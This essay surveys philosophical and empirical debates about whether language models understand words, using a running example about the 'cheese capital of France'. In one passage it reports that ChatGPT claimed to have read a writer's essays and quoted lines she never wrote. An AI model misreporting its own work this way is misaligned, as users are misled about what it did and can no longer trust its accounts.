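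Mixing the two speakers' instructions in random order would help show whether a model keeps a record for each person or relies on its recent success. A model that keeps separate records should trust Pia's next instruction even if Lisa has just misled it, while one that relies on recent success would trust both speakers less. The experimenters could then tell the model that Lisa has started checking her instructions, and test whether it trusts her more before it gets any new results.

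### Should a model answer, list or ask?

When someone asks for the cheese capital of France without explanation, a model can choose a town, list several, or ask what they want to know. In Ellinger and Groh's study, models rarely asked, even when a question was ambiguous. The researchers added an owl to the conversation about a helicopter and a drum, so that "it" in "Why can it fly?" could mean the helicopter or the owl. On such questions, the models committed to an answer about 78 per cent of the time on average, and 97 per cent when the user also asked for simple language.

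Asking for simple language can also hide other meanings of a word. When asked to define "bat", GPT-4o mini normally listed meanings that included the animal and the sports equipment, and invited the user to give a context. When asked for a definition in simple language, it described only the animal. An English learner who asked for simple language might not find out that the word has other meanings.

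Ellinger and Groh changed this behaviour by training a small Llama model on pairs of good and bad replies about flying things. On ambiguous questions about other subjects, its share of acceptable replies rose from 13 to 96 per cent. But the scoring treated every request for clarification as acceptable, and the trained model asked for clarification 60 per cent of the time. The test contained only ambiguous questions, so it couldn't show whether the model had also learned to ask when there was no need, as Gemini tended to do with Pia.

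The calculation for Build What I Mean also works for the cheese question. Let *p* be the probability that the model's best guess is what the user wants, *D* how much worse a wrong answer is than a right one, and *c* the cost of asking. If a question will settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when:

c < (1 − p) × D

In ordinary conversation, *D* is small because a user who gets the wrong town can say so. A short answer that gives its reason is therefore better than a clarifying question. The model could suggest Poligny for its Comté and add that an importer would do better at the trade fairs in Tours or Paris. A short list like this also lets users recognise what they need, even if they hadn't thought about the different ways a town can lead in cheese. A long list would be less helpful because the user would have to sort through it.

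Information about the asker changes *p*. If the importer mentions her suppliers in her letter, or writes that the trip is for her retired parents, the model can interpret "capital" without a clarifying question. Her earlier messages can also help, as long as the model checks whether they are relevant to this request.

A model that can act on its answer has more reason to ask, because *D* is larger. Suppose the importer tells it to book her a weekend in the cheese capital of France, and it assigns an 80 per cent probability to her wanting a holiday in Poligny. That would be enough to suggest Poligny. But if she is hoping to meet suppliers, a non-refundable booking could cost her several hundred euros, so the model should ask before booking.

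## Does interpreting words correctly amount to understanding them?

A model that asks the importer what she wants before booking her weekend behaves as if it understood her. Researchers disagree about whether any language model really understands. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a 2022 survey of people who work on language processing, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

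Suppose the model tells her, "Poligny is the cheese capital of France if you love Comté, but you'll meet more suppliers at the fair in Tours." We can ask whether that sentence means anything, as it would if a travel agent had written it. We can also ask whether the model means anything by it, or understands it. These questions can have different answers, since a photocopier can reproduce a guidebook's meaningful sentences about Poligny without understanding them.

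### Learning from form alone

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text can't learn what words mean. On their account, meaning connects language with something outside it. Text contains only the forms of words and their order, so a model trained on text alone never encounters that connection. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) describes the example that made the argument famous. An octopus listens in on two people talking on land until it can use their words correctly. If it then has to find a coconut, its skill with the word "coconut" won't help, because it has learned only which words go together.

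Millière and Buckner connect this with a problem that Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Someone who tries to learn a language from a dictionary written in that language only gets from one set of symbols to another. Bender also points out, in lecture slides, that babies don't learn a language from television or radio alone, because they need people to interact with. This evidence about babies doesn't rule out that something else could learn in a different way, from text with far more words than any child hears.

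In 2021, Bender and three co-authors called a language model a "stochastic parrot". *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* quotes their definition of a model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". On this view, readers of the reply about Poligny supply its meaning themselves. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender said in a lecture that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking a model a question to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers.

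The comparison is wrong if taken literally, because the best models choose the right dictionary sense about 95 per cent of the time, and that accuracy would need an explanation even in a toy. Bender may mean instead that a model produces true and false sentences by the same process, which doesn't check them against the world. This claim is easier to defend, though training on mostly accurate text makes accurate sentences more likely.

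Margaret Mitchell, one of the co-authors, narrowed the claim in a 2026 blog post. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, she wrote that "AI systems" don't count as stochastic parrots, and defended the phrase as a way to discourage people from treating AI as human. So a chatbot that looks up the dates of the Tours fair before answering presumably isn't a parrot, though the language model inside it may still be one.

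Critics of the octopus argument object that text carries more than form, because people write about the world and their use of words reflects how things are. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2021 study in which a model trained on text recovered much of the arrangement of colours (orange lies between red and yellow, for example). Bender and Koller could reply that the arrangement doesn't tell a model which word goes with which colour.

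Patel and Pavlick's rotated worlds support this reply up to a point. GPT-3 did about as well with those wrong labels as with the right ones, so its training text hadn't firmly linked the word "left" to that direction. But after seeing a few labelled grids, it could label some others correctly, though not reliably. Text may therefore leave out fairly little. If someone showed the octopus a few other fruits and named them, it might have a reasonable chance of finding the coconut.

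Millière and Buckner also argue that models may do more than predict tokens, even though that is what developers first trained them to do. A student who studies only to pass exams may still learn some chemistry. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, adds that a model has room to memorise only a small part of its training text. To guess the rest, he argues, it needs some knowledge of how things are related, for example that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle.

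### Does meaning need an intention?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't have such intentions. On their view, the reply about Poligny means nothing, however useful it is.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case for requiring intentions begins with ambiguity. Suppose Sita sees something in a window, takes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would still judge that she said something false. Her listeners could more sensibly have taken her to mean the cricket bat, but her words were about the animal because she intended them to be. If a model produced the same sentence without any intention, they conclude, nothing would make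 it about an animal rather than a cricket bat.

They extend the argument to words in general. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention determines which variety they are speaking. Any string of marks could also belong to countless languages that nobody speaks.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only modest intentions, because a child can use a word without knowing what a convention is. Sita has such an intention simply because her concept of the animal led her to say "bat". They deny that models have even this. Text reaches a model as numbered tokens, and they say that "bat" gets the same vector whatever it refers to. The same type of network can also learn from brain scans or proteins, and they see no sign that it distinguishes numbers that stand for words from other numbers.

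Their point about "bat" holds only for the vector that a model looks up at the start, before attention adjusts it to the context. After that, a model may have one internal state for the animal and another for the cricket bat, and either can lead it to produce "bat". That is close to what they require of Sita. They can reply that a state may distinguish two uses of a word without representing an animal. But that is the same objection as the one about the octopus and the coconut, which doesn't depend on ambiguity, so ambiguity alone doesn't establish their conclusion.

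Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe the dispute as a puzzle about three claims that can't all be true:

- What chatbots write is meaningful.
- Words are meaningful only if whoever produces them intends to communicate.
- Chatbots don't intend to communicate.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give up the claim that chatbots write anything meaningful. Stone and Stojnić keep that claim and drop the requirement that meaningful words have an intention behind them, which they think fails for people too. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may slip and say "Rats belong to the family Felidae." The sentence is false rather than meaningless, and the speaker would lose a point for it in a quiz, despite never intending to use the word "rats". In another of their examples, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" for a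 child and accidentally sends it to a nurse. If the nurse tests a patient at four, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions.

In their view, a mark counts as a word if the process that selected it has a history that leads back through other speakers to the word's origin. Waves that wash the shape of "Spain" into the sand have no such history, but a model does, because it learned its words from text that people wrote. A model can use words without intending to follow the conventions of English, just as a chess program makes real moves without intending to follow the rules.

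This account also explains Sita's sentence, since she used the word for the animal by selecting it from her vocabulary. The accounts disagree when someone selects a word they didn't intend, as in the slip about rats, and there Stone and Stojnić seem to be right. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the doctor and the quiz contestant both intended to communicate something. A slip shows that a word's meaning can differ from what the speaker intended, but not that words would mean anything if their producer had never intended anything.

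Context-dependent words are a harder case for Stone and Stojnić, who argue that rules of language settle their meaning too. "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her" sounds as if it uses the wrong pronoun for Reagan, even to a reader who can tell that the writer meant Thatcher. A rule seems to force the wrong reading. The connection between sentences can also matter. "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He likes spinach" is baffling, they note, unless the reader has learned that Istanbul is the capital of spinach. Similarly, a sentence about suppliers would suggest that "cheese capital" concerns trade. But if nothing else in the conversation helps, it is hard to think of a rule that would settle whether the phrase refers to fame or tonnage.

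Stone and Stojnić also argue that people who criticise a chatbot have to treat its output as meaningful. For example, in 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It claimed to have read them and quoted lines she hadn't written. To call that claim false, we have to give its words their ordinary meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye can explain this too. They say that readers pretend a competent speaker wrote the text, and so give it an "ersatz meaning" they can learn from. The importer could find out about the fair in Tours even if the reply were strictly meaningless, so its usefulness to her doesn't show which side is right. Even if Stone and Stojnić are right, the model may not understand her. They call meaning "a low bar" that a system can clear without having a mind.

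### Meaning as a network of concepts

Piantadosi and Hill think the octopus argument wrongly assumes that a word gets its meaning from what it refers to. They argue that a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, which philosophers call its conceptual role. People's writing reflects those relations, so a system that learns to predict the writing can learn at least some of the meaning.

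One of their examples is the postage stamp. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass, or so small that nobody could see them, and intelligent ants might use a scent as a stamp. We would call any of these a stamp if the sender paid for it and attached it to a letter to get it delivered. "Perpetual motion machine" also means something, though no such machine can exist. "Capital" fits this account well. Nobody can recognise a cheese capital by its appearance, but someone who knows how places, activities and rankings are related can work out which town it is.

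On this view, the octopus lacks only part of the meaning of "coconut". It may know that coconuts grow on palms and contain a sweet liquid. Similarly, people before modern chemistry couldn't have identified water as H₂O, but their word for it still had meaning. Piantadosi and Hill think a model's grasp of meaning can also be partial, and that experience of the world would enrich it.

They consider it an empirical question how much a model can learn about these relations from text. They compare this to AlphaFold, a network trained to predict the shapes of single proteins. It often arranges a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although it has never encountered one. A network can therefore infer something that its data reflect but don't contain. This makes it plausible that a model could recover concepts from text, but it doesn't show how fully text reflects those concepts.

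A model that can only respond to the phrase with "Poligny" has shown little sign of having a concept. If it can also work out what would make another town the capital, Piantadosi and Hill would credit it with more of the word's meaning, but they would still expect it to lack the parts that depend on having seen a town or a cheese.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the same pattern of relations can fit different things. A sentence with "and" is true only if both parts are true. An AND gate, an electrical component, follows the same pattern because its output is on only if both inputs are on. The pattern alone doesn't show whether it concerns truth or electricity. A defender can answer that "and" is a very small pattern, and that larger patterns fit fewer things. Two dots on a blank sheet could stand for any two towns, but a sheet with a dot for every town in France could hardly be a map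 of anywhere else.

Another of their thought experiments could strengthen the objection, although they use it to deny that models respond to whether text can be understood. They imagine a community whose sentences look exactly like English but have very different meanings. A model trained on that community's writing would end up identical to one trained on ours. But it is hard to see why such people would write the same sentences. If "cheese" meant gravel, they wouldn't write "cheese melts on toast" unless "melts" and "toast" also had different meanings. Hilary Putnam argued that changing enough meanings together could leave the truth or falsity of every sentence unchanged. But if relations between words can't determine what a model's words are about, they can't determine it for people either, and something else must do so in both cases.

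Millière and Buckner also point out that if every relation counts toward a word's meaning, learning one new fact about Comté changes what "cheese" means, and probably no two people mean the same thing by it. The philosopher Ned Block, who helped develop the theory, also thought that a concept's role includes its links to perception and action, which a model trained on text mostly lacks. Piantadosi and Hill could reply that some links are optional, but they would then need to explain how many a word can lose before it stops meaning anything.

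### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a word refers to something because of how a community has used it, regardless of what the individual speaker knows or has experienced. The words in a model's training text have these histories of use, so if the model belongs to the community, its own words refer too.

Mandelkern and Linzen give the example of a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano comes from one sentence, which says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Kurt Gödel proved that, so Luke's only real belief about Peano is false. But if Luke repeats the sentence, he still says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would have said nothing about anyone. The difference, they argue, is that Luke got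 the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. Speakers can also rely on experts, so someone who can't tell elms from beeches still refers to elms with the word "elm".

By the same reasoning, a model that had learned only that Poligny is in Normandy would be wrong about Poligny. The reply to the importer would be about the town in the Jura, even though the model has never been there. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this, because it is unclear whether models belong to our linguistic community.

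Mandelkern and Linzen draw on Saul Kripke, who gave one reason for doubt. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor. Kripke thought a speaker must intend to use a name as others do in order to preserve its reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that if such an intention is necessary, it must be slight enough for small children to have, and leave open whether models have it.

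The philosopher Steffen Koch argues that models don't need the intention Kripke relied on to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones. In Millière and Buckner's summary, he says that developers design models to reproduce the patterns in people's writing, and that this design keeps the uses in line instead. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names are connected with human chains of communication, but holds that the model's sentences can still be true or false.

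Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that many names belong to more than one person or place. France has several places called Poligny, and if a model had only one vector for the name, the name's history would trace back to all of them. But the context can give the name a different vector for each place, as it can for "bat".

Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial. A less ambitious reply uses J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which is producing a language's words in a grammatical order. Austin distinguished this from a rhetic act, in which someone uses the words with a definite sense and reference. A pupil who reads out a Latin sentence she can't translate performs only the phatic act. If phatic acts are enough for using language, then models use language, whether or not the word "Poligny" refers to anything when they produce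 it.

The pupil doesn't understand the Latin, though, so this reply separates using language from understanding it. Søgaard argues that the history of words doesn't guarantee understanding either. A badly trained model might have learned only that capital letters often follow full stops, yet its words have the same history as a good model's. If that history were enough for understanding, the bad model would understand as much as the good one. Mandelkern and Linzen can accept this, because they claim only that a model's words may refer. "Poligny" could refer to Poligny even in an answer that the model got right by luck.

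### Judging models as we judge people

Herman Cappelen, who defends minimalism with Ernie Lepore, shares with Josh Dever a bolder view of models, which they call the Whole Hog Thesis. As Stone and Stojnić quote it, the thesis is that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", with beliefs and desires of its own. Cappelen and Dever therefore answer the puzzle about intentions by saying that chatbots have intentions.

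Cappelen and Dever argue that we credit other people with understanding because that fits everything they say and do, and that crediting ChatGPT with understanding makes sense of its conversation too. They think such judgements are reliable enough that philosophers should hesitate to overrule them. If a travel agent sent the importer to Tours and her parents to Poligny, gave good reasons and corrected a wrong date when asked, nobody would doubt that the agent understood "cheese capital". On this view, we have the same grounds for saying that a model understands it.

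But such impressions can be mistaken. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist by turning users' remarks into questions. He reported that users felt they were talking to a sympathetic listener. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a longer conversation would have exposed ELIZA, so a harder test would solve the problem.

Block's 1981 thought experiment suggests that no test would be hard enough to prove understanding. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible response to every possible conversation and simply looks up the right one. It would pass any test of conversation, but few people would say it understood anything.

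Nobody could build this machine. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, sequences of 20 tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones would be far too many to store. Millière and Buckner also note that language models produce text that isn't in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. A model's good conversation is therefore evidence that it does more than look up answers. Block's example is still a reason to care how a system produces its answers, so studies of a model's internal workings are relevant to whether it understands.

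Models also don't always behave like people. GPT-4o explained a rhyme scheme correctly, failed to follow it, and then recognised that the words didn't rhyme. Anyone who judges understanding by behaviour has to count this failure as well as the fluent conversation, and might conclude that a model understands "capital" but not "rhyme". Stone and Stojnić add that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what a communicative intention would consist of in a system like ChatGPT.

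### Where the positions part

Søgaard classifies views about models with two questions. One is whether a model has learned how words are related in meaning, which he calls inferential semantics. The other is whether its words refer to anything, which he calls referential semantics. He finds five positions in the literature:

| Position | Has the model learned how words are related in meaning? | Do its words refer to things? |
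|---|---|---|
| Form only | No | No |
| Relations only | Yes | No |
| Matching structure | Yes | Yes, because its representations have a structure like that of the things |
| Inherited use | Yes | Yes, because of the words' history |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on people's feedback |

He places Bender and Koller under "form only", Piantadosi and Hill under "relations only", and Mandelkern and Linzen under "inherited use". The table has no separate category for the argument about intentions. Søgaard suspects that people who say models learn only form would, if pressed, accept that models learn relations and deny only that the models' words refer to anything. That fits the octopus example, in which the octopus failed because it couldn't find the coconut.

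Søgaard argues that the "relations only" view doesn't explain how researchers can match words across languages without a dictionary. A program can line up the vectors for English words with those for words in another language because the two sets have similar structures. Researchers have also lined up models' vectors with representations of images.

Matching "cheese" with "fromage" only links two words, so it gives Bender and Koller little reason to change their view. Matching words with images is better evidence of understanding, because a program with a camera might then be able to find the coconut. Søgaard calls a link between a word and another representation, such as an image, weak reference. Strong reference would be a link between a word and the thing itself.

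Philosophers who hold the "chatbots only" view, such as Patrick Butlin, think that learning from conversation with people connects a system's words with the world. Søgaard imagines a model that already does so well that training on feedback leaves it unchanged. The resulting chatbot would be identical to the original model, yet on this view only the chatbot's words would refer, which Søgaard finds absurd.

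People who think that reference depends on history don't have to agree. A perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a real one only in its history, and Luke's sentence differs from the ants' in the same way. But if two identical models differed only in their history, it would be odd to say that only one of them understood "capital", since both would do equally well at every task. This is a reason to think that understanding doesn't depend on history in the way that reference does.

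Søgaard thinks both history and structure can give words their reference, with history better suited to proper names and structure to words for things like colours. In the reply to the importer, "Poligny" would refer to the town because of the name's history. The model's ability to use "capital" would depend more on how it relates places, activities and rankings.

### Does understanding "cheese" require tasting it?

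Some words seem to require more experience to understand than others. A woman who has never tasted cheese because of a milk allergy could run the cheese fair in Tours and understand "the cheese capital of France" as well as her customers do, because the phrase is about which town leads in cheese. But she might not fully understand what they mean when they call a Comté "nutty".

She has at least seen and handled cheese, which a model trained only on text has not. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine someone closer to the model's position, Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen of text that he controls with his brainwaves. He gradually learns to converse and can write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to accept that his words refer to things outside the chamber.

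But Izzy is human, and readers probably imagine that he feels trapped. So although the example suggests that words can refer to things without much perception, it doesn't show whether they could do so without consciousness.

In 2021, Blaise Agüera y Arcas used the writings of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to argue that no particular sense is necessary for people to develop concepts. Bender (2026) objects to the comparison with models. She says that he can't show that models have inner lives and relationships as people do, and that the comparison dehumanises Deafblind people. Even if he is right about people, it doesn't follow that a system could do without all the senses, since Keller learned words through touch.

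Perception and consciousness are different requirements for understanding. A robot with a camera and a chemical sensor might be able to tell Comté from Roquefort, and so connect the words with the cheeses, without feeling anything. Some philosophers would say it still didn't understand the words. Mandelkern and Linzen note that someone might think forming an intention requires consciousness, which would make consciousness relevant to the dispute about chatbots' words.

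John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, from 1980, illustrates the intuition that someone can use words correctly without understanding them. Searle imagines sitting in a room and following written rules for answering questions in Chinese, a language he can't read. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. A common reply is that Searle is only part of a system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't.

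The example is persuasive partly because Searle would notice that he didn't understand. In ordinary life, feeling that you understand isn't a reliable sign that you do. Someone can feel sure that they understand "cheese capital" and still think it means a seat of government, and people interpret most of what they hear without noticing how they do it. People can define understanding to include conscious experience, but they will then need a theory of consciousness to decide whether a model understands "capital", and tests of how it uses the word may not help.

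Whether a model has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for their own sake, is another question. Most people think a cow's suffering matters even though the cow understands nothing about the cheese trade, and a model might understand the trade very well without feeling anything. A good answer about Poligny therefore provides hardly any evidence about whether a model has feelings or interests, which is what someone worried about harming models needs to know.

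### Which disputes could evidence settle?

According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Pavlick thinks that researchers have to study models' representations to learn whether they have the structure that grounding requires, because thought experiments alone can't settle the question. This is a good approach to any claim about what happens inside a model. Researchers can find out whether a model has separate states for the two meanings of "bat", and whether changing one state affects what the model writes. They can also train a program to match a model's words with images of some foods, then test whether the program can pick out foods that were not in the training set. If the program failed with every model, that would be a good sign that text leaves out too much.

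Hattiangadi and Schoubye could agree with Stone and Stojnić about every number in a model and still disagree about whether its sentence about a bat means anything, because the two pairs have different theories of what gives any sentence its meaning. The evidence for those theories is largely judgements about cases such as Sita's and the slip about rats. Researchers could collect these judgements from people who haven't heard the theories. They would need neutral wording, because a philosopher's comment can sway readers, as Hansen and Chemla found with Austin's story. A clear pattern would favour one theory for people's speech, but we would still have to decide whether to extend that theory to a machine that has never intended anything.

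Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "understand" means. When the importer asks whether the model understands her, she may want to know whether she can rely on its advice about Tours. She can learn that by checking how it has handled similar requests. But she may want to hold the model to what it wrote, as she would hold a travel agent to a promise. For that, she also needs to know whether it meant anything by the words.
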